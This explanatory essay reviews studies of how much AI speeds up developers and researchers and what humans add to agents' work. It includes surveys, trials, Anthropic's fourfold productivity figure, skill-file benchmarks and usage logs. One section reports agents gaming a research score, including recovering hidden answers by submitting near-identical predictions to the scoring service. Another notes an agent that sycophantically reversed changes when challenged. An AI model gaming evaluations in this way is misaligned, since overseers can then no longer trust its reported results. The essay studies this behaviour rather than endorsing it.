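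Familiarity with the type of task seems to have mattered too. The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves close to expert, and on those they could do from memory. On unfamiliar tasks, the AI could be very helpful. A developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another learned from Cursor that the project contained a helper function for testing.

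This suggests that uplift is smallest where the person knows most. But someone who knows a project thoroughly is also best placed to correct an agent working on it. Experts may therefore contribute more when working with AI even though it helps them less, and a study of uplift alone could make their partnership with AI seem to matter least.

The AI's errors created more work because reviewers on these projects enforce high standards, including tests, documentation and consistent formatting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of what Cursor generated. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, all of them said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to get the AI to solve a problem, then discarded its work and solved the problem by hand. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that Claude 3.7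 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a change for these projects, but left out tests and documentation. METR's later review of changes from such projects found the same gaps.

The trial can't show how much time the high standards added, since no developer worked to lower ones. The same AI output could plausibly have saved time on a prototype that nobody else had to read. The size of the projects probably added time too. Developers reported that the AI did worse in complex code and large files, and that it sometimes made strange changes elsewhere in the code that they then had to find and remove.

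The remaining explanation is overconfidence. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so it shouldn't have slowed them down much, but they may have kept using it because they thought it was helping. Some may also have knowingly accepted slower work because it felt easier, and for them the slowdown wasn't entirely a loss. One developer said working with AI felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

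Several other explanations had less support, including that developers took longer because they did more within each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, but this could be due to chance. Those who said their tasks had grown in scope were also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

Lack of practice is harder to judge. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which at first suggested that skilled users benefited. A second developer, who was slower with AI, later corrected their reported prior experience to over 100 hours. Counting both developers together reduces the gain to roughly zero.

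The slowdown also appeared in most of the checks on the measurements. It was 25% when measured by the length of the screen recordings, compared with 24% by the developers' own reports for the same tasks. Some changes had not been reviewed by the end of the study, but extreme assumptions about how long the corrections would have taken moved the estimate only to 14% or 23%. The effect was therefore probably real for these people, tools and projects. It is not good evidence about developers in general, and Becker and colleagues say that AI might well have given a large speed-up on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

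### The follow-up and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had already switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

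An 18% reduction in task time makes a developer about 1.22 times as fast, and a 4% reduction about 1.04 times. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is hard to interpret because only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they chose new tasks.

The larger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More and more developers said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they had picked themselves, and some declined to take part. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

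An invented example shows how much a developer's choice of which tasks to submit can distort a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI reduces five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25, a saving of about 38%. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI doesn't help, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of zero.

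Tasks dropped after random assignment probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too short and the estimated benefit of AI too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers harder to recruit and less patient.

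Parallel work can also bias the results. A developer who starts an agent and works on an unrelated task while it runs may not know how to report the time. Counting all the time until the agent finishes makes AI look slow, while counting only the minutes of attention makes it look fast, so the bias could go either way. Such a trial also measures one task at a time, so it will tend to miss the benefit if agents help mainly by letting one person run several at once.

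Some developers also said that the finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Time savings aren't comparable when the quality of the work differs, and it's unclear which way this affected the averages.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. It thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but treats its data as very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right. The refusals show that developers had come to value AI highly, but they don't show how much faster it made them, because the participants in the first trial also believed AI was making them faster.

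METR has considered assigning AI access by developer instead of by task. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit developers willing to work without AI altogether. Its later fixed-task experiment avoided refusals by giving every participant a model, so it did not compare working with AI to working without it.

### Asking people: value and speed

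When people won't work without AI, researchers can still ask them to estimate its effect. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more they were producing that they, their team or its leadership cared about. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

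Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would not have spent 120 hours on that website. If it is worth as much to the academic as eight hours of ordinary work, the week produced the equivalent of 44 hours of work instead of 40, so its value rose by a factor of only 1.1.

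Value could rise by more than speed, for instance if AI lets someone do an important analysis they couldn't have done alone. METR expects the opposite to be more common, because AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them. It was surprised that the gap between the speed and value answers wasn't wider.

People also find value hard to estimate, and small changes in the question can alter the answer. Respondents were asked how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in one month without AI. The answers should have been roughly reciprocal, so that someone who answered two months to the first question answered one half to the second, but they often didn't match. Respondents were also asked how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire. These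 numbers were expected to be higher because dividing work among several people has its own costs, but they weren't clearly higher.

Respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and two times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The first figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at around the same time. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but their tasks took 19% longer, which made them about 0.84 times as fast. The survey covered a different population doing different work, so its respondents could be right about themselves, but the similarity to the developers' mistaken estimate is no reason to trust the survey figure.

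There are other reasons to think the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the participants regularly used Claude Code, so the sample probably overrepresents people with strong views on AI. METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, overcorrected them, or had work that benefits less from AI. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

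METR also examined seven respondents, a small part of the survey, who had reported a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. None of their answers clearly held up. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew about agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

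The respondents at least seemed to mean what they said, since the median participant would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This is a very rough measure of value, because METR used a model to guess the salaries and an employee who produces more doesn't necessarily earn more.

### Anthropic's fourfold figure

The most disputed estimate comes from Anthropic, which polled its research staff in March 2026 on how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median of the 130 answers was around four times, according to the company's June essay *When AI builds itself*.

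According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, the poll was informal and took place on Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff estimated how much AI had increased their output over the previous week, choosing from eight options: 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, or 20 or more times. An accompanying example specified core projects that the team would have worked on with or without AI. Anthropic wanted only a quick estimate, and answering was voluntary.

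The system cards give a geometric mean of about four times, not a median. A geometric mean limits the influence of a few very high answers and can fall between two options. Four times wasn't an option, so the median of the 130 answers could be exactly four only if half of the staff chose three or less and the other half chose five or more. The answers varied widely, which neither average shows.

Anthropic gave few details when it first published the result in April. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that nobody could tell what the number meant. The most demanding reading it considers, which it calls serial labor acceleration, is that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. A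 weaker reading is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The figure might also refer to how many additional employees the AI is worth, which is a less impressive claim because four people working side by side usually achieve less than one person working at four times the speed.

These readings can produce very different numbers for the same person. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, METR imagines a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. The table adds a calculation that assumes the researcher also split the day equally between coding and meetings before AI.

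| Question about the researcher | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the coding? | 4 hours ÷ 1 hour | 4 times |
| How much longer would today's work have taken without AI? | (16 + 4) hours ÷ 8 hours | 2.5 times |
| How much faster could the researcher do a day's work from before AI? | 8 hours ÷ (1 + 4) hours | 1.6 times |

Anthropic's poll is worded most like the last question, because it refers to projects that staff would have done anyway. But people with a few seconds to answer may well think of the coding and forget the meetings. METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys tend to think about the tasks they now do with AI, which would also inflate the result.

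Redwood Research guessed that the true serial labor acceleration was around 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It had low confidence in this estimate and offered no measurement to support it. It also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 times than 4 times. It wanted a careful survey of people who understood the different definitions, preferably run by an outside party. METR similarly recommends asking managers, who can compare the output of many employees and may be less inclined to judge by how fast the work feels.

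Anthropic agrees with much of this. In the Opus 4.7 system card, it says it is highly uncertain about the number and doubts that quick reactions to such a question can give reliable data, particularly as many employees now do different work than they did when models were weaker. It considers the poll more useful for tracking changes over time, and warns that individual productivity doesn't translate one-for-one into faster research. In the June essay, Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", citing METR's finding that developers overestimate it. But it still found it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

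The two positions are closer than the figures of four and 1.55 make them look. As the table shows, a fourfold speed-up on half of someone's original work makes the whole only 1.6 times as fast. This may or may not describe Anthropic, because the poll didn't measure how much of its researchers' time goes into things that AI doesn't speed up.

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

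### Estimating time savings from 5,305 transcripts

Researchers can also study records of what people did with AI instead of asking for their impressions. A researcher at METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven members of its technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher estimated how long the completed work would have taken without AI and divided this by the time the person spent on it.

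Time with AI was the total of all ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, with each period counted once even if several sessions were running. For the time without AI, one model shortened the transcripts and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would have needed for the successful parts. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, as did time spent setting up the agents or fixing silly mistakes they had introduced.

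The savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff really were, for reasons beyond the small sample.

The researcher compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, but mostly too high. The model tended to count a task as successful if the person left without complaining. Because it processed one session at a time, it could count the same work twice when someone started again after a failed attempt, and it couldn't detect when a later session had undone an earlier one. It also based its estimates on a typical experienced engineer, whereas staff mostly work on things they specialize in and would have been faster.

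The choice of tasks inflates the figures further. Transcripts contain only the work people chose to do with Claude Code, so they leave out meetings and other work AI didn't help with. They also include jobs that nobody would have done by hand. One staff member reviewed eight completed changes and judged that three and a half of them wouldn't have happened without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. As with the academic's website, the hours saved on such jobs are a poor measure of the value gained.

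Counting typed messages also leaves out some human effort. Someone who reads an agent's output for half an hour and then sends one reply is recorded as working for ten minutes. The more carefully people review the agent's work, the more this method will exaggerate the time they save.

For a few days, METR also asked several of the staff how much faster they had worked with Claude Code. All their estimates were lower than the figure from the transcripts, and most fell below its 90% confidence interval. In the 2025 trial, people's own estimates were too high. If they still are, the transcript figures are too high by even more, although METR's staff may be unusually cautious about such claims.

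The staff member with the highest savings had an average of 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with between 1.05 and 1.5 for the others. Across the group, savings also tended to be larger on days when more agents ran at once. Running agents in parallel may be a real improvement that trials of single tasks miss, or people may give the extra agents less important work. In either case, someone who supervises several agents has less attention for each, so uplift might rise while each agent gets less human input.

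### No study included the AI working alone

None of these trials, surveys or transcript analyses measured what the AI would have produced on the same tasks without the person. They can therefore estimate only uplift, which the 2025 trial shows would be a misleading measure of human contribution. Its developers were slower with AI, so the uplift was negative. But when METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make changes to similar projects alone, none of the 15 changes METR reviewed was fit to merge. The tasks were different, so one result can't be subtracted from the other, but it's fairly clear that people were adding a great deal to the AI's work even while the AI was slowing them down.

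A large uplift can also accompany a small human contribution, as in the hypothetical program conversion, where the uplift was tenfold. Anthropic's poll could have produced its fourfold figure whether its researchers' choices of approach were decisive or hardly mattered. For the same reason, the apparent growth in uplift since 2025 can't show whether people are becoming less important to the result.

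A second, smaller survey at Anthropic dealt more directly with what people add. Eighteen employees compared Mythos Preview with an entry-level researcher or engineer. According to the Opus 4.7 system card, about 13 thought the model could already manage a day-long task by itself, including the usual ambiguities. Only about two thought it understood the priorities of the team and the organization as well as a new employee would, and just one considered it a full replacement for such an employee. Other weaknesses they reported included taste, verification and following instructions.

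Three of these correspond to prioritization, taste and grounding checks, so the people who worked with the model every day thought it still lacked several things a person might supply. But nobody tested whether the model's results improved when a person made up for these shortcomings.

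## What people add to AI: experiments that vary the person's part

To measure what a person adds, researchers have to change what the person does while keeping the agent and the task the same. METR's developer trials instead changed whether people could use AI. A few later experiments come closer to this comparison, but none varies more than one or two of the inputs a person might supply.

### The same task and hours, with a different model

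In METR's fixed-task pilot of 30 November 2026, participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to speed up a training script as much as participants using Opus 4.6 did in eight hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot solves some problems with METR's earlier trials, but it varies the model rather than the person.

METR chose the task, so participants couldn't leave out tasks on which AI helps most or add tasks that only AI makes worthwhile. But the result covers a single task, which is unusually easy to verify because an agent can time the script after every change.

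The figure of 1.8 counts only active human hours, so a model that needs fewer instructions could look faster even if the work took just as long from start to finish.

The speed-up of 1.8 between the two models doesn't measure how much the people contributed, as an invented example shows. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes at first, and participants with Opus 4.6 bring it down to 20 minutes by the end. Those with Fable 5 then reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours. If Fable 5 could also get there in 4.4 hours with only the written task, its partners would have added nothing up to that point. If it got stuck at 40 minutes alone, they would have been responsible for the whole improvement from 40 to 20. The speed-up would be 1.8 in both cases.

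Comparing mixed teams can also hide differences between the models. If people rescue the weaker model more often, the teams' results will be closer than the models' results would be alone. People can even reverse the models' ranking, as happened with Codex and Claude Code in the CollabSkill experiment.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR published a study in August 2026 of agents doing optimization work alone and drew a hypothetical curve for people and AI together. That curve should lie above the curves for people alone and AI alone if people choose well when and how to use the AI. METR added that this isn't guaranteed, because people with AI had sometimes done worse than people alone in its own earlier work.

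### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) compared people with agents on the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. People may later face a larger version of this problem, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The weak teacher labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and the strong student has to learn as much as possible from those labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

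PGR = (A − W) / (S − W)

Here W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and A is the student's accuracy with the method being tested. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, a method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in what Anthropic describes as five further days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

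The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. The researchers were also tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had working code for the researchers' versions from the start. Still, the agents clearly didn't need a person to propose methods, run experiments or interpret the results. It is unknown whether they would have done better with one, because the study had no separate condition in which a researcher worked with them as a partner.

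Before the agents began, people chose the problem and how to score it. They picked two small models with a large gap in ability, so that there was something to recover, and kept each training run under two hours. They assembled three datasets, in which the models had to judge chat answers, solutions to math problems and computer programs. They checked that a model couldn't pass by remembering its training data, and balanced the right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't use difficulty to guess which were right. They also built a forum where the agents could share findings and a store for their code.

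Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work toward without exploiting their flaws. That fits their result, but their experiment didn't test it. The people and the agents both worked on a problem that was already well defined, so the experiment can't show how much worse the agents would have done if they also had to define it.

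### Whether starting directions helped

The project varied one human input, the research directions given to the agents at the start. In one team of nine agents, each began with a different, loosely described direction. Another team of nine got no directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score.

The difference seems to come from variety. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods, and the researchers tracked how evenly the team was spread over them, using the Shannon entropy:

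H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas that belong to family i. If nine agents each pursue a different family, H is about 3.2 bits. If seven choose the same family and the other two each choose a different one, H drops to about one bit, and if all nine choose the same family, it is zero. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, but the directions largely prevented this.

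It is less clear that the directions helped because somebody had chosen them well. A script that drew nine directions at random from a list might have worked just as well. Wen and colleagues lean toward this view, and write that it's debatable whether this kind of research needs taste or just diversity. They also report that agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure. If the researchers had used their own judgment to shorten the list, they might have removed some of the best options.

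Each condition had only one team of nine agents, and teammates read each other's findings, so one agent's lucky discovery could improve the results of all nine. The difference between the teams is therefore less certain than it would be if the 18 agents had worked independently.

Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. In smaller runs during development, the researchers required agents to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, test it and then train the model, in that order. Agents did better without a prescribed order, because they could first run a small experiment to test an idea's main assumption. Giving them a long list of specific ideas also slowed progress considerably. Many ideas that looked sound in advance didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted effort they would otherwise have redirected. Claude had written that list, so this isn't evidence against ideas from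 people, but a person's list could fail in the same way.

Wen and colleagues didn't repeat these development runs at full scale. Together with the main comparison, the runs suggest that a person can help by giving agents different starting points, and can do harm by planning the agents' steps for them.

### Checking what the score means

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the math data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the programming data, they wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

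In the most elaborate trick, an agent recovered hidden answers from the scoring service by submitting its predictions twice, changing only its answer to one question, and seeing which version scored higher. To save effort, it did this only for the five questions it was least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

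None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. The researchers chose the chat data for the main experiment because it was the hardest to exploit, and used the math and programming data only to check whether the discoveries carried over. The best method worked on both, while another worked on math but failed on programming.

Checking whether the number the agents were trying to raise still measured the right thing, a form of premise correction, was probably the clearest human contribution in the project after the initial set-up. The agents had little reason to check this, but people who cared about the original problem did. A second model might also have caught some of the tricks if told to look for them, but the project didn't compare runs with and without a human check.

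Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but it improved the result on Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, which is within the range of random variation. They suspect this was partly because they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. One attempt with one method is weak evidence that the agents' discoveries don't transfer, but it is a reason not to treat 0.97 as a measure of how close the agents came to solving the larger problem.

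In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce common failures such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. Researchers had again built the measures beforehand.

### Handing over the whole job or one step at a time

Agents in the Anthropic project could work for days without anyone explaining the problem again. Everyday software maintenance is less tidy. Kumar and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers work on open issues in projects they had already contributed to. Each developer spent about an hour with Cursor's agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. An issue counted as solved if the developer was satisfied enough with the fix to submit it, even if some configuration or testing remained. Developers dropped four of the 33 issues for outside reasons, such as doubts about whether the issue was valid, and solved 16 of the other 29.

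Some developers gave the agent the entire issue at once, which worked 38% of the time. Others divided the issue into steps and reviewed each one before asking for the next, which worked 83% of the time. These percentages are less precise than they look. Elsewhere, the paper attributes 18 issues to developers who worked step by step and 15 to the rest. At those success rates, at least 17 issues should have been solved, not 16, however the four dropped issues are split between the groups. The most likely reason is that some issues involved both approaches, since developers whose first request failed often switched to smaller steps.

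For other kinds of input, the paper gives counts.

| What the developer did | Issues solved when they did | Issues solved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent expert knowledge | 14 of 22 (64%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Expert knowledge here means information the agent couldn't get from the issue or the test results, such as a project's practice of not capping the Python version it accepts. Developers who only passed on error messages and issue descriptions did worse. Kumar and colleagues advise against being such a "human router", and a script could now do much of that work.

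The numbers are small, and Kumar and colleagues deliberately ran no statistical tests on them. Fisher's exact test gives a rough estimate of how often chance alone would produce such differences. If expert knowledge had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 19% of the time. For handwritten code, the figure is about 2.5%. The test assumes that the issues are independent, but some developers worked on several, so both figures are too low.

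The main problem is that developers decided for themselves what to do, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Someone who already understands an issue can divide it into steps, explain the relevant conventions and write part of the fix, but would also be more likely to solve it with any tool or none. The type of issue matters too. Developers solved all five bugs that affected only the user interface, but just five of the 13 other bugs.

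The causation could also run the other way. A developer can refine and finish a solution with a few lines of code if the agent gets close, but has little to refine if it gets nowhere. Successful issues averaged 10.3 messages and unsuccessful ones 7.1, but this may only be because people gave up on hopeless cases sooner.

Some of the bias may work in the opposite direction. One developer who had used Cursor before trusted it with self-contained issues and guided it through those that involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, the step-by-step approach was used on harder issues, and its true advantage would be larger than it looks. People probably also test by hand more when something already seems wrong, so the lower success rate when they do is not evidence that grounding checks are useless.

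Human input could also introduce mistakes into the code, because the agent in the study tended to agree with whatever the developer had said last. One developer complained that the agent would undo a change as soon as anyone called the change wrong. Another avoided this by asking questions, such as whether a change might have bad consequences, and the agent then found unnecessary checks in the code that the developer hadn't known about. Later models may be less compliant, but nobody has rerun the study with one.

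### Expert knowledge written down in advance

Researchers have tested expert knowledge much more rigorously when it is supplied as written files. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can open when a task calls for it, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist between one and four hours. Each of 18 combinations of model and agent software attempted every task three times with the files and three times without, and automatic tests checked whether each attempt succeeded. Nobody intervened in either condition, so the difference in success comes from the files.

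The success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, or by 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

For three combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skill files. One session read the task and wrote the files, with instructions not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with only those files. The table shows the change in success rate compared with having no files.

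| Agent and model | Curated files | Files the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The model's own files didn't help, which suggests that not just any extra instructions will do. But they failed partly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the knowledge. In some runs, the second session never found the files, and in others, writing them displaced work on the task. The remaining problem was confidently wrong content. *SoK* (2026) summarizes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which curated files produced almost the same gain, 16.2 points, but the model's own files produced a loss of only 1.3 points. So it's fairly safe to say that the model's own files didn't help, but how much they hurt depends on the details of the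 test.

*FinSkillBench* (2026) makes it less likely that agents overlooked the files. On its investment tasks, agents loaded the files they had written in nearly 98% of runs, excluding one model, yet accuracy rarely improved. The paper attributes this to the difference between writing down a procedure and having one with tested scripts and exact guidance on where to find the data.

The ten tasks that benefited most from the curated files gained 67 points on average, typically because the files gave tested default settings, quirks of a data source or the exact format a result had to have. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points, while software engineering tasks gained 11.6 and mathematics tasks 9.7, probably because models already know more of the standard procedures in software engineering and mathematics. Tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20 points, but those with exhaustive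 documentation gained less than one.

The curated files lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The files for those tasks typically prescribed a procedure that was correct but too elaborate, or replaced a simpler approach the agent would have chosen by itself. Wen and colleagues saw the same thing with their fixed workflow. In both cases, agents did better when given facts they couldn't work out, but worse when told how to proceed.

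The gain of 16.6 points would be smaller on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference and chose files from the top quarter for quality. They also had no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length. People may not have written every word of the files, since the check for AI-written text covered the task instructions but not the files. The experiment isolates the value of giving the agent good, specific know-how before it starts, whoever wrote it.

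In May 2026, *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reported that files created by agents raised success rates, but by less than files written by people. By October, *Skill∞* (2026) had introduced a method that starts from a generic file and improves it automatically. On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, its agent succeeded 60.7% of the time with these files, 56.4% with human-curated ones and 45.5% with none. Files written by the model in the ordinary way still did slightly worse than no files, at 42.9%.

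The human-curated files remained well ahead in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The automatic ones did much better in software engineering and mathematics, though there were only five mathematics tasks. The comparison also favors the automatic method because it tailors its files to a single task, whereas Li and colleagues required the human-curated files to suit a whole class of problems.

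Much of the human advantage in the original experiment may therefore have come from somebody having already tried the procedures and learned which ones worked. People learn this over years in a field. An agent may be able to learn it through repeated attempts, at least when it can tell whether an attempt succeeded. When it can't, or when each attempt is expensive, files written by people are likely to stay useful for longer.

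Written knowledge also takes little human time, because a specialist can write a file once and any number of unattended runs can use it. The human contribution to each result may then be large even though nobody spends time on that task, and a log of interventions would not record it.

### Inputs that remain untested

The best evidence concerns what people supply before a run. SkillsBench tests context and know-how with repeated runs of the same tasks, and the Anthropic project tests loosely worded directions with one team in each condition. Neither tests the choice of goal or measure of success, because each study kept both fixed. To test those choices, researchers would have to give different people the same broad aim, let each person define a problem and a score, and see which problems and scores led agents to useful results.

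The evidence on what people contribute during a run is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues saw developers correct the agent, supply missing facts and check its work, but the developers mixed these together and chose when to do them. No experiment seems to randomly assign grounding checks or premise corrections during long engineering tasks, or to separate the effect of a correction's content from the effect of making the agent look again. Decisions about when to stop are just as hard to assess, because people in these studies usually stopped when the session ended or the score stopped rising.

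Taste is even harder to study. SkillsBench used automatic tests to judge outcomes, and the Anthropic project used a numerical score. Choosing the more elegant of two equally successful methods would not have improved the result on either measure. An experiment on taste would need judges who use the results for some time without knowing who chose them, which would take far longer than running a test.

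## What usage logs show about who decides and who interrupts

Companies that sell agents have records of millions of ordinary sessions, which cover far more people and kinds of work than any experiment. Like other logs of interventions, these records are better evidence of what people do than of how much those actions affect the outcome.

### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude take turns. This leaves out automated pipelines and single-prompt runs, which make up a substantial share of use and include much of the work that people delegate most completely.

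To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the transcripts instead of a researcher. It listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

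Suppose an accountant asks Claude for a script that finds overdue invoices. The accountant defines "overdue" as more than 30 days late and asks for the result as a spreadsheet. Claude decides that the job is done when the script reproduces last month's list, and it chooses the programming language, the file to edit and the commands to run. The accountant has made three of the four planning decisions, and Claude has made the fourth and all three execution decisions.

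A count like this weights every decision equally, although a wrong definition of "overdue" would ruin the result and a different file format would hardly matter. It also doesn't measure whether Claude would have decided any worse. And sometimes the agent has largely made a decision that is counted as a person's, as with the causal inference specialists who mostly chose whichever option their agent favored.

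Developers describe a similar division of labor. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Only 34% gave agents a high degree of autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any of 11 activities, compared with 53% in testing. But differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2%. How much autonomy agents get seems to depend more on the developer than on the activity, so developers keeping most of the planning is weak evidence that planning needs a person.

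### Expertise and success

The transcripts also allow a comparison between people who know their task well and people who don't. Claude rated each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating applies to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script must enforce.

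Anthropic measured success in two main ways. A model judged from the transcript whether users had fully or partly achieved their goals. "Verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it showed clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
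|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone but novices) |

The low figures for verified success don't mean that most sessions failed. Many successful sessions simply leave no firm evidence in the transcript.

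These rates adjust for some differences between the groups. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, on the same subject, with a similar estimated price on a freelance marketplace. It also compared software professionals only with each other, and did the same for everyone else. So experts didn't do better merely because they brought more valuable tasks or used Claude later, when the models had improved. But these categories are broad, and experts may still be better at choosing tasks that suit an agent.

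The troubled sessions are also hard to compare because experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, their tasks were worth about twice as much on average as those of novices in trouble. If experts were stuck on harder problems, the gap between 4% and 15% may understate how much their knowledge helped. But the gap may overstate this if novices who get stuck on routine jobs are unusually bad at directing an agent.

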